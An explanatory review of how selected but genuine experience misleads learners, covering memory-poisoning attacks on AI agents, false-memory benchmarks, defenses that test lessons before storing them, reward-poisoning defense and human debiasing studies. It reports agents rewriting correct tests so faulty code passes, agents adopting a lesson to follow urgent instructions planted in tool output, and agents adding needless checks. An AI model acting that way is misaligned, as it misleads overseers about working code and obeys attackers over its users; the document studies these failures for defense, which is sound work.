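### How a true case can teach a false rule

Suppose export tool A succeeds on 80% of ordinary nights and tool B on 50%. On the 2% of nights with very large files, tool A always fails and tool B succeeds 90% of the time. The table shows how the tools compare as the share of large-file nights in the records the learner sees changes, assuming both tools have run on the same mix of nights.

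| Large-file nights in the records | Tool A's success rate | Tool B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the true share) | 78.4% | 50.8% |
| 25% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 100% | 0% | 90% |

All the records in the table could be genuine. A learner that sees mostly large-file nights would still conclude that tool B is better, even if it calculates both success rates correctly. More records chosen in the same way would only make it more confident. If it sees only large-file nights, it can't discover that file size matters, because size never varies.

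Agents also learn lessons that are too broad even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that free-form lessons often helped on tasks similar to the original one but did harm where they no longer applied. Narrowing the scope of some harmful lessons kept their benefits and reduced the harm.

In a software maintenance example from *The Memory Trap*, agents correctly updated outdated tests for working code and wrote notes about what they had done. In later sessions the code was faulty and the tests were right, but the agents often changed the tests so that they no longer caught the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 82.3% of runs with its own notes, 0.8% with the full transcripts of the earlier sessions, and 3.2% without any memory. For this model, almost all the harm came from turning the experience into a note.

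Summarizing can remove doubt as well as conditions. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products that condense conversations into stored facts. When given a tentative remark that a user called Alice had been promoted, both stored a definite statement that she was an administrator. With that statement in memory, five models approved 81% of a fixed set of access requests. When "probably" was added to the statement, two models approved none and the other three approved 24–40%. The same thing happened without an attacker when the remark had once been true but the products never received the correction.

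### Testimonials and prediction fraud

A seller can mislead people with true testimonials by deliberately leaving out the failures. If a diet works for 1% of 10,000 customers, the seller has 100 true success stories to publish. Failures can also go unreported when no one intends to deceive, as with divination.

People respond to such stories even when they also have the statistics. In a 2001 experiment, Peter Ubel, Christopher Jepson and Jonathan Baron asked people to choose between two heart treatments. Everyone read the same success rates, but their choices changed with the mix of patient testimonials. Warnings don't reliably correct this. In 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission stopped treating "results not typical" as sufficient protection for advertisers after its research found that consumers still expected results like those in the testimonials.

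Prediction fraud works by selecting the audience instead of the stories. A fraudster tells half of 1,024 people that a share price will rise and the other half that it will fall. After the price moves, the fraudster writes only to those who received the correct forecast and splits them in half the same way. After $n$ rounds, $1024/2^n$ people have seen only correct forecasts.

| Round | People who have seen only correct forecasts |
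|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 |

The last person could check all ten forecasts and find no mistake. Ten correct forecasts are strong evidence by the usual standards, because a guesser would get them all right only once in 1,024 tries. They multiply the odds that the sender can predict prices by 1,024. But if those odds were one to a million beforehand, they are about one to 1,000 afterward, so the last person should remain doubtful.

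The evidence is even weaker for someone who hears the story from the fraudster. The scheme always produces one person with ten correct forecasts, just as a perfect forecaster would, so the existence of such a person doesn't favor either explanation. The listener needs to know how many people received forecasts and what the others were told.

The British illusionist Derren Brown demonstrated the method in a 2008 television program, *The System*. He sent horse-racing tips to 7,776 people, dividing them into six groups for each race and giving each group a different horse. After five races, one woman had received five winning tips. She then let Brown bet £4,000 of her money on a sixth race before learning how the system worked. This single case shows that the method can persuade someone, but not how often it does.

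### Misleading cases in an agent's memory

Earlier memory poisoning attacks mostly planted harmful content directly. AgentPoison (2024) put malicious records into an agent's memory or knowledge base, and MINJA (2025) used ordinary queries to get an agent to store them itself. In Nakayashiki's study, only four of the 11 models responded much to an explicit instruction planted in memory.

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would write the harmful rule itself. An attacker with only an ordinary user's access gave the agent cases whose solutions were right in unusual circumstances but rarely worked elsewhere. Each case came with an alarming story about what could otherwise go wrong. The agent then summarized its experience as a general rule and applied that rule to ordinary tasks. The table shows the accuracy of an agent that used GPT-5.4.

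| Task | No memory | Memory of ordinary cases | Memory of misleading cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 96.0% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| Medical questions | 91.7% | 93.1% | 69.4% |
| Tool use | 98.2% | 100% | 96.5% |

In one medical example, an agent had concluded that it should always favor the diagnosis with the most severe possible consequences. It then received a question about a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya, a viral disease that is rarely fatal. The agent chose dengue because it is more dangerous. Acting on a small chance of serious harm can be sensible, but the task was to identify the most likely disease.

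In tool use, the agents mainly became less efficient. Their average number of steps per task rose from 1.3 to 3.1 because they had learned to make unnecessary checks. One agent looked up the weather before booking a flight to an indoor business meeting.

The true cases had little effect by themselves. In math tests with GPT-4o, the attack caused errors on 8.9% of questions when the agent saw only the unusual problems, 14.6% when it also saw the solutions, and 59.1% when the alarming stories were included. Those stories described hypothetical disasters, not the agent's own experiences. The study is therefore good evidence that correct cases can mislead an agent when combined with alarming stories, but much weaker evidence that selected experience alone can. Mixing in ordinary cases also weakened the effect, as the example with the two tools suggests.

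Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of selection in *MemForm*. They gave agents memories formed from the same pool of genuine records, varying which records were kept but not how many. On multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly both without memory and with a fair selection, a misleading selection produced the unwanted answer in 52.4–84.3% of cases, depending on the model.

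When the agents formed their memories from the whole pool, accuracy on these questions rose from 28.8% to 96.2% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 47.6% to 93.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The whole pool also contained more evidence, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from fair selection.

Another test gave agents records that were accurate but misleading about when a practice applied. The agents learned something true but applied it too widely. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 99.4% of questions correctly within the range where the practice worked, but only 26.7% outside it. Testing an agent only on cases like those in its memory would have missed the problem.

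The order of the records also mattered: Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right answer 83.5% of the time when the records were in random order, but only 62.4% when the researchers ordered the same records to mislead it. The size of this effect depended on how the agent updated its memory. The researchers chose the records and their order directly in artificial scenarios, so these results measure how strongly agents react, not how easily an outsider could arrange such records in a real system.

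### Irrelevant details in memory

A learner can treat a detail that happens to appear in every stored case as part of the rule. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, built a benchmark for what they call false memory, which includes this error. In one set of math examples, the agent always had to double a total on "Tuesday". A new question also mentioned Tuesday but asked only for the total, which was 61. The agent answered 122, then recognized that the correct answer was 61, so it hadn't simply failed to do the arithmetic.

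Every Tuesday in the stored examples involved doubling, so the agent couldn't have learned from them whether the weekday mattered. It should have relied on the new question, which explicitly set the doubling aside. But mentioning the doubling at all could have prompted the agent to do it, which makes the case harder to interpret.

More examples made a related error worse. On another question from the same set, the agent correctly answered 50 with one to eight stored examples, but doubled the result to 100 with 12 or more.

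The agent's confidence in its answers poorly predicted these errors. On math questions that kept the misleading detail, a score based on confidence ranked a false-memory case above a sound one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A method that compared the model's internal activity on the old and new questions did so 79% of the time. This method requires access to that activity, which users of most commercial models don't have.

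The benchmark involved no attacker and tested only small models, with three to eight billion parameters. It shows how such an error can arise, but not how common it is in current agents.

### Are more capable agents easier to mislead?

Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable to the attack, because they follow instructions better and draw lessons from their experience more readily. In their math tests, the attack caused errors on 30.6% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and 59.1% with the larger GPT-4o. The rates for three other large models were between 53.1% and 60.3%, so the comparison depends mainly on one small model. The measure also counts only answers that would otherwise have been right, and a weaker model gets fewer right to begin with.

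GPT-5.4's accuracy fell more than GPT-4o's in math (70 percentage points compared with 51) but less in medicine (24 compared with 44). GPT-4o ran in simpler agent software, so these differences may not reflect the models themselves.

*The Memory Trap* offers a better comparison because it used the same procedure for several Claude models. After learning to repair outdated tests, the agents worked on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Without memory, four of the models cheated at rates between 28% and 30%. Their own notes raised the rate by four percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5, 19 for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.8. Those four results alone would have made the trend look convincing, but the rate for Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%.

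*When the Manual Lies* (2026) also reports that the most capable models were often the most vulnerable, but it tested false tool descriptions, not misleading memories. Some smaller models resisted only because they couldn't carry out the complicated instructions, which can make a weak model look safe.

In other studies, some strong models resisted misleading experiences. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports that most agents trusted contaminated memories, while Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant than the rest. GPT-5.4 was only moderately aware of the problem, so high capability didn't guarantee resistance. In Nakayashiki's test of lessons from chance failures, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models generally made fewer errors when turning failures into lessons.

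The results in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) didn't consistently rise or fall with model capability either. After retrieving a planted memory during a related task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it 60% of the time, Gemini 3.1 used it 89% of the time, and four other models, including GPT-5.5, used it 79–83% of the time. In *MemPoison* (2026), harmful effects were common in all ten models.

These percentages measure different things. A misleading experience does harm only if the agent stores a false rule, retrieves it, and follows it on a task where it is wrong. A more capable model might write a clearer false rule and follow it more faithfully, but it might also be better at noticing that the rule doesn't fit. *Hidden in Memory* measured use after retrieval, while Nakayashiki gave every model a log that contradicted the bad lesson. Pan and colleagues left out questions that a model had already answered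 wrongly, so each model faced a different set. They warn against treating their figures as a safety ranking.

How much planted content affects later tasks also depends on the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found large differences between systems. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to store and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. If developers build such agents around their strongest models, those models will appear more vulnerable than they would with a simpler memory system.

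The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that greater capability makes agents easier or harder to mislead. To test such a claim, researchers would need to give many models the same memory system, records and tasks, and report separately how often each model wrote the false rule itself and how often it followed a false rule it was given.

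## Evidence that attribution can be made reliable

A reliable attribution method keeps the behaviors that cause success, drops those that only coincide with it, and limits how far an outsider can steer the result. It does this within the number of trials the learner can run. Meeting only some of these conditions is easy. For example, an agent that stores no lessons avoids storing false ones, but it also fails to learn that the disk check helps.

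Two objections apply to almost every remedy. An adversary who supplied the misleading experience may also control the test used to check it, and a learner cautious enough to reject coincidences may miss a real change.

### A randomized test of the export job

The most direct way to find out whether clearing the cache helps is to let chance decide when the agent does it. Each night, just before the export, the agent draws a random number to decide whether to clear the cache, and records the draw before it sees the result. It also fixes the number of nights in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes it more likely to mistake a lucky streak for a real effect.

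The number of nights depends on the size of the effect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates without and with the behavior. A common standard accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Each group then needs about

$$
n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}
$$

nights, where 7.85 follows from the two accepted error rates.

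| Success rate without and with the behavior | Nights per group | Total nights |
|---|---|---|
| 65% and 95% (the disk check) | 24 | 48 |
| 80% and 90% | 197 | 394 |
| 80% and 85% | 903 | 1,806 |

Detecting a 10-point effect therefore takes about 13 months, while the disk check's effect would be detectable in seven weeks. Halving the effect makes the test more than four times as long.

An agent with 20 habits can test them all on the same nights by drawing a separate random number for each, as long as the habits don't interact much. But even if all 20 were useless, about one would appear to make a difference. Detecting a 10-point effect while keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% would take about 750 nights.

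If the behavior works, testing it also loses some exports, because the agent has to skip it on some nights. With an even split, the agent would skip it on 197 nights and lose about 20 exports. Skipping it on one night in ten would lose about 13, but the test would last 1,334 nights.

Replaying runs from a saved state could shorten the experiment from a year to a few days. If the software can repeat the same chance events with and without clearing, about 80 pairs of runs would be enough to detect a 10-point effect, provided that clearing never spoils an export that would have succeeded.

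Random assignment doesn't stop an attacker from altering the results. An attacker who knows which nights had no clearing could create a false 10-point effect by changing about 20 of those nights from successes to failures. Hiding the assignment from whoever records the results makes this harder, because changes made without knowing the group tend to affect both groups equally.

A long test can also miss a change in the environment. Suppose clearing the cache does nothing for the first half of the 394 nights, then adds 10 points after a software update. The average effect over the whole test is 5 points, which the test would detect only about a quarter of the time.

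### Testing a lesson before storing it

A self-improving agent can run a smaller version of such a test on each lesson it writes. Falsification-gated self-evolution, a method that *When Should Agents Remember?* introduced in November 2026, does this in six steps:

1. After a run, a language model proposes up to three lessons. Each one states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and which verifier can check it.
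2. The agent adopts the lesson temporarily, without saving it to memory.
3. The system assembles three sets of test cases. Eight are new tasks on which the lesson should help. Another 16 try to break it, for example with tasks that look similar but need a different action. The last 16 are tasks that the agent could already solve.
4. The agent's results with the lesson are compared with its results without it. To pass, the lesson must raise the average score on the first set by at least three points, fail on no more than 5% of the second, and lower the average on the third by no more than one point.
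5. If the lesson helps but is too broad, the system narrows its condition once and tests it again.
6. The system stores a lesson that passes and stops using it if it later fails too often.

One lesson for the agent was to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. It raised the score by 10.4 points on the first set but failed three of the 16 cases meant to break it, including requests to create a second event. The system then narrowed the condition to requests for a new time when exactly one event matched. This reduced the gain to 7.6 points but eliminated the failures.

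Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions that appeared in a tool's output. This also helped on several tasks but failed five of the 16 cases, some of which contained planted instructions. No simple condition separated the good uses from the bad ones, so the system rejected the lesson.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the underlying model, 3.6% of the lessons stored by the new method later made the agent perform worse on tasks outside the test. The figure was 7.9% for the best competing method, ACE, which keeps revising a written playbook. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the new method completed 78.8% of tasks and ACE completed 68.2%. The next table shows the results when the researchers removed or replaced one part of the method.

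| Version | Stored lessons that did harm | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| No narrowing of conditions | 4.4% | 37.1% |
| No monitoring after storage | 6.5% | 39.0% |
| No previously solved tasks | 8.1% | 38.2% |
| No new tasks on which the lesson should help | 8.2% | 36.8% |
| Language-model judge instead of a verifier | 9.4% | 36.7% |
| No cases meant to break the lesson | 10.6% | 37.4% |
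| Free-form lessons | 11.3% | 35.6% |

The cases meant to break a lesson prevented more harm than either of the other two sets. With only eight cases, choosing them for the particular lesson exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as choosing them at random.

### What a passed test guarantees

Sixteen cases provide limited evidence. One failure in 16 is more than 5%, so a lesson must pass every case, but a lesson that fails 10% of the time will still pass all 16 in 19% of tests. A perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 17% at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 cases without a failure.

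The paper proves a guarantee for a stricter version of the gate, which uses confidence limits instead of raw averages. That version needs far more data than the eight new tasks used in the experiments. With three candidate lessons and a 5% chance of error divided equally among the three measures, about 4,700 new tasks would be enough, by the paper's worst-case formula, to confirm that a lesson measured at 10 points above the required gain really meets the requirement.

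The guarantee also covers only tasks like those in the test. If real tasks differ from the test cases by a total variation distance of 0.1 (roughly, a mismatch in 10% of cases), the failure rate could be up to 10 percentage points above the guaranteed limit.

This matters most when an adversary has shaped the agent's history, because some test cases come from old tasks and from variations on the run that prompted the lesson. If an attacker has filled that history with very large files, a lesson to prefer export tool B might pass every test and still fail on ordinary nights. Test cases from an independent source would help only if the attacker doesn't control the verifier. The method accepts only test cases that a verifier can score consistently, but that requirement doesn't rule out a compromised verifier, whose scores can also be consistent.

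The gate can also reject sound lessons. Suppose the agent solves each of the 16 old tasks 90% of the time, with or without a new lesson, and tries each task once under each condition. A single task that succeeds without the lesson and fails with it exceeds the one-point limit. This would happen to 78% of harmless lessons by chance alone. Repeating the runs and using the same random numbers in both conditions, which the method does where possible, would reduce these false alarms.

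In the researchers' comparisons, a more conservative gate stored few harmful lessons but improved the agent much less. A gate can also be slow to accept real changes if it reruns old tasks in a saved copy of the old environment. If tool A breaks permanently, for example, a correct lesson to switch to tool B would look harmful in a copy where tool A still works.

### Rules that can lose their status

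*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses changing environments more directly. Its system stores rules about how the environment responds to actions, in the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, Y will happen". The system proposes a rule when an outcome contradicts its prediction, or when the agent needs to know something before it can choose an action.

A new rule can prompt an experiment, but it can't guide the agent's ordinary decisions until it has enough support, which in most of the tests meant at least two runs involving different objects. The event that suggested the rule isn't enough, and a success the agent achieved by following the rule doesn't count as independent support. This guards against self-confirmation, which can preserve a false lesson.

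If a rule later fails, the system first limits it to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the agent stops relying on the rule, though new support can restore it. The system retires a rule completely when repeated failures leave it with no support.

In the ALFWorld household simulation, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 66.4% of tasks with EvoBelief and 42.5% with a matched system that couldn't use learned rules. When both systems could also consult records of earlier actions and their results, the rates were 68.7% and 57.5%. The gap was smaller because the records already provided part of what the rules contributed.

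The researchers tested rule changes in small grid worlds with a locked door, three keys and a box to lift. A blue key opened the door for the first 20 episodes, then without warning only a green key did. The table gives success rates before and after this switch. Two versions of the task also had an extra rule that a language model wouldn't expect.

| Extra rule | No learned rules, before | No learned rules, after | EvoBelief, before | EvoBelief, after |
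|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| The box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0% | 0% | 61.7% | 95.0% |
| The unlocked door opens only with empty hands | 1.7% | 0% | 78.3% | 81.7% |

The extra rules stayed the same after the switch, which helps explain why EvoBelief sometimes did better in the second half. The researchers had used the episodes with extra rules while building the system. On new episodes of this kind, EvoBelief succeeded 69.6% of the time overall, compared with 1.3% for the system without learned rules.

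In one series, the rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the system discarded the old evidence for it. The agent used experiments and its general knowledge to succeed again in episode 24, and it confirmed the rule about the green key in episode 26. It needed only a few episodes to adapt to the change.

### Where EvoBelief's evidence is weak

Without experiments, the agent's success rate in the grid worlds fell from 79.2% to 0.4%, because the important rules never gained independent support. Requiring repeated support made no clear difference. In a separate set of episodes, the agent succeeded 69.6% of the time with the requirement and 68.3% when it could act on a rule after one supporting case. Wang and colleagues report this as a null result and note that these worlds are deterministic, so a single clear observation is usually enough.

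Repeated support matters more when outcomes depend on chance, but two cases would often be too few. If an export succeeds 80% of the time whether or not clearing is done, it will succeed on both of two nights with clearing 64% of the time. Chance failures would also look like counterexamples to a true rule, since the export still fails on one night in 20 after a disk check. The researchers say such environments need statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

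Two successes also don't show that the export would have failed without clearing. EvoBelief can compare competing explanations, and it doesn't count a result as support for any one of them if they all predict it. This keeps the agent from wrongly crediting the clearing only if one of the explanations it compares is that the export would have succeeded anyway.

The system has also discarded a correct rule by mistake. In an early version of a plant-growing task, it had worked out which nutrients the plants needed, but it dropped the rule after seeing a patch of soil with the right nutrients where nothing grew. Plants also need a seed, and the system couldn't see whether the soil contained one. An adversary could exploit the same weakness by staging apparent failures of a useful rule or two successes for a false one.

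Choosing a demanding test in advance offers better protection against coincidence. In a simulated reactor laboratory, EvoBelief had to find a formula linking a property of a crystal to the frequency that activated a reactor. Before accepting a formula, it used the formula to predict the result for an untested crystal, recorded the prediction and then tested it. A wrong formula is unlikely to predict a precise frequency by luck, whereas a useless habit can easily precede a successful export. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed ten of 12 tasks at the normal level and seven of 12 at the harder level. The three other agents completed none.

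### Whether agents use what they store

Even a true lesson does no good if the agent ignores it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing or removing agents' stored experience affected their performance, across four memory systems and nine sets of tasks.

Agents usually did worse when the researchers emptied the records of complete past runs or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. Changing short written lessons had much less effect. Agents often did about as well when the researchers garbled the lessons, swapped in irrelevant ones or replaced the text with meaningless symbols.

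ReasoningBank is the clearest case because it supplies only written lessons, without full records that could also affect the agent. On four groups of WebArena tasks, removing the lessons lowered the success rate of an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. But replacing them with false or meaningless text made little difference and sometimes helped slightly, so some of the benefit seems to come from having a block of text in the prompt, whatever it says.

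Comparing an agent with and without a lesson can therefore overstate the lesson's effect, because any text in the same position might raise the score. A fairer test would add a third condition with irrelevant text of the same length, like the placebo in a medical trial. Nakayashiki's two-tool study used an irrelevant fact for this purpose.

That study also shows that agents don't always ignore the content of lessons, since the models' own lessons led some of them to switch to a worse tool. The results may differ because of what each study measured. Nakayashiki's lessons concerned the one choice the model had to make, while a web task involves many steps that a given lesson might not affect. A lesson can also change an agent's actions without changing whether it succeeds.

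Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak effect to vague lessons, models' preference for information in the current task, and tasks that models can solve without help. Larger models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons. Ignoring lessons makes an agent harder to mislead with a false one, but also harder to correct.

### A defense against altered rewards

The methods so far assume that the learner sees real outcomes. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies how much a learner can still guarantee when someone may have altered all the rewards. Its defense works backward from the altered rewards to the true rewards that could have produced them.

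This is possible because the defense makes strong assumptions about the attacker. The attacker makes the cheapest change that puts the target policy $\pi_\dagger$ ahead by a margin $\epsilon_\dagger$, where the cost is the Euclidean distance between the true and altered rewards. The learner knows how actions lead from one situation to the next, and it knows the margin or an upper limit on it. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result:

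$$
\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \rho_R^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat R = \mathcal{A}(R, \pi_\dagger, \epsilon_\dagger)
$$

Here $\rho_R^{\pi}$ is the score of policy $\pi$ under rewards $R$, and the attack $\mathcal{A}$ turns the true rewards $R$ into the altered rewards $\hat R$ that the learner sees.

In the earlier example, export tool A succeeds 80% of the time and tool B 50%. An attacker who wants tool B to lead by 0.05 makes the smallest change by lowering A's average reward to 0.625 and raising B's to 0.675. A learner that knows the margin notices that B leads by exactly that amount, so the true rewards could be $0.625 + \alpha$ for A and $0.675 - \alpha$ for B, where $\alpha$ is zero or any positive number. If it uses tool A with probability $p$, its true average reward is

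$$
p(0.625 + \alpha) + (1-p)(0.675 - \alpha) = 0.675 - 0.05p + \alpha(2p - 1)
$$

If $p$ is below one half, a large $\alpha$ could make this result arbitrarily bad. At one half, $\alpha$ drops out and the result is 0.65. Raising $p$ above one half lowers the guaranteed result, so the learner should set $p$ to one half and choose between the tools at random.

| Policy | Average reward in the altered log | True average reward |
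|---|---|---|
| Always use tool A | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Always use tool B | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| Choose at random | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Without the defense, the learner would always use tool B and lose 0.30 compared with the best policy. The defense halves that loss to 0.15, although the learner never identifies the better tool.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that the defended policy's true score is never lower than its score under the altered rewards, as long as the assumptions hold. They also limited how much it can lose compared with the best policy. If actions don't affect which situations come next, the loss is at most

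$$
\max\left\{\hat\Delta,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_\dagger + \epsilon_\dagger\right) + \hat\Delta - \epsilon_\dagger\right\}
$$

where $\Delta_\dagger$ is the loss without a defense and $\hat\Delta$ is how far the defended policy trails the attacker's target in the altered log. For the two tools, these are 0.30 and 0.025, so the limit is 0.15, exactly what the learner loses.

The limit weakens when actions more strongly influence later situations. In some of these cases, the defended policy could do worse than the policy the attacker wanted, although it would still achieve its guaranteed minimum.

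### What the defense gives up

The learner usually has to guess an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the guess is too low, the defense does nothing. If the limit is 0.05, for example, an attacker could choose a margin of 0.06 by changing each tool's reward by 0.18 instead of 0.175. The learner would then detect no attack and always use tool B.

A high guess about the size of an attack makes the learner perform worse when nobody has tampered with the rewards. Suppose the logged success rates of 80% and 50% are correct, but the learner assumes an attacker could have created a gap of up to 30 percentage points. It can't tell whether the difference is real, so it chooses at random and succeeds only 65% of the time. The second objection therefore applies strongly here, since a learner that suspects large attacks will also disregard large real differences.

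In simulations with 9 and 18 situations, the defense clearly improved results whenever the guessed limit was at least as high as the attacker's margin. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack made the defense less effective, because the learner could no longer recognize the exact gaps that an attack leaves behind. Real logs always contain some noise, so the guarantee is most useful as proof that a learner that knows enough about how the attacker works can limit the damage from false rewards without knowing the true ones.

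### Teaching people to make the comparison

People who overrate a useless medicine often fail to compare recovery with and without it, so researchers have tried teaching them to make that comparison. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013) describes an 80-minute workshop for secondary school students at a technology summer camp. The analysis included 60 students, whose average age was about 14 and a half.

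At the start of the workshop, the researchers attached a small piece of ferrite to each student's wrist and falsely claimed that it improved physical and mental abilities. The students then solved mazes and other puzzles while wearing it, but never without it. Afterward, the researchers explained why this couldn't show whether the ferrite worked, and why a fair test needs a comparison.

Half the students did a version of the medicine task before the workshop and half did it afterward. Those who did it afterward judged the medicines more realistically. The task included a medicine that worked as well as a useless one. This matters because a lesson that only made students doubt everything would also lower their ratings of the useless medicine. But the students did the task on the same occasion as the workshop, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit lasted or carried over to beliefs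 they already held.

Briefer lessons have a smaller effect on adults. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which American adults recruited online decided which of 40 patients received a useless drug. In the first, half of the 245 people in the analysis read a short explanation of how clinical trials compare treated and untreated patients. In the second, with 258 people, the instructed half also judged three drug companies' claims and received feedback.

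Across both experiments, the instructions lowered the drug's average rating by 7.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 14.2. In the first experiment, they accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings that the other factors didn't explain. The frequency of recovery, which doesn't indicate whether the drug works, accounted for 22% on the same measure.

A sizable illusion remained when 80% of patients recovered. The table shows how many standard deviations the average rating was above zero, the correct answer.

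| Instructions | Standard instructions only | With the added lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| Explanation and three practice cases | 0.95 | 0.62 |

The lesson may have worked mainly by changing which evidence people collected. People who took the lesson gave the drug to somewhat fewer patients, so they saw more recoveries without the drug. After the researchers accounted for this, the remaining effect of the lesson was 3.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The study can't rule out a small direct effect on how people weighed the evidence.

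In a later experiment, people saw all the results together on one screen, and the lesson did improve their judgments directly. A clear summary may therefore help people apply what they have learned, since they don't have to remember and count individual cases. Some illusion remained after the lesson when recovery was common.

Choosing one's own comparison cases helps, but many people learn about remedies from advertisements and acquaintances. Someone who has learned to compare recovery rates could still reach the wrong conclusion from testimonials that leave out the failures. The adult study also tested only a useless drug, so its lower ratings don't show whether the lesson made people better at recognizing a drug that works or only more reluctant to believe that a drug works.
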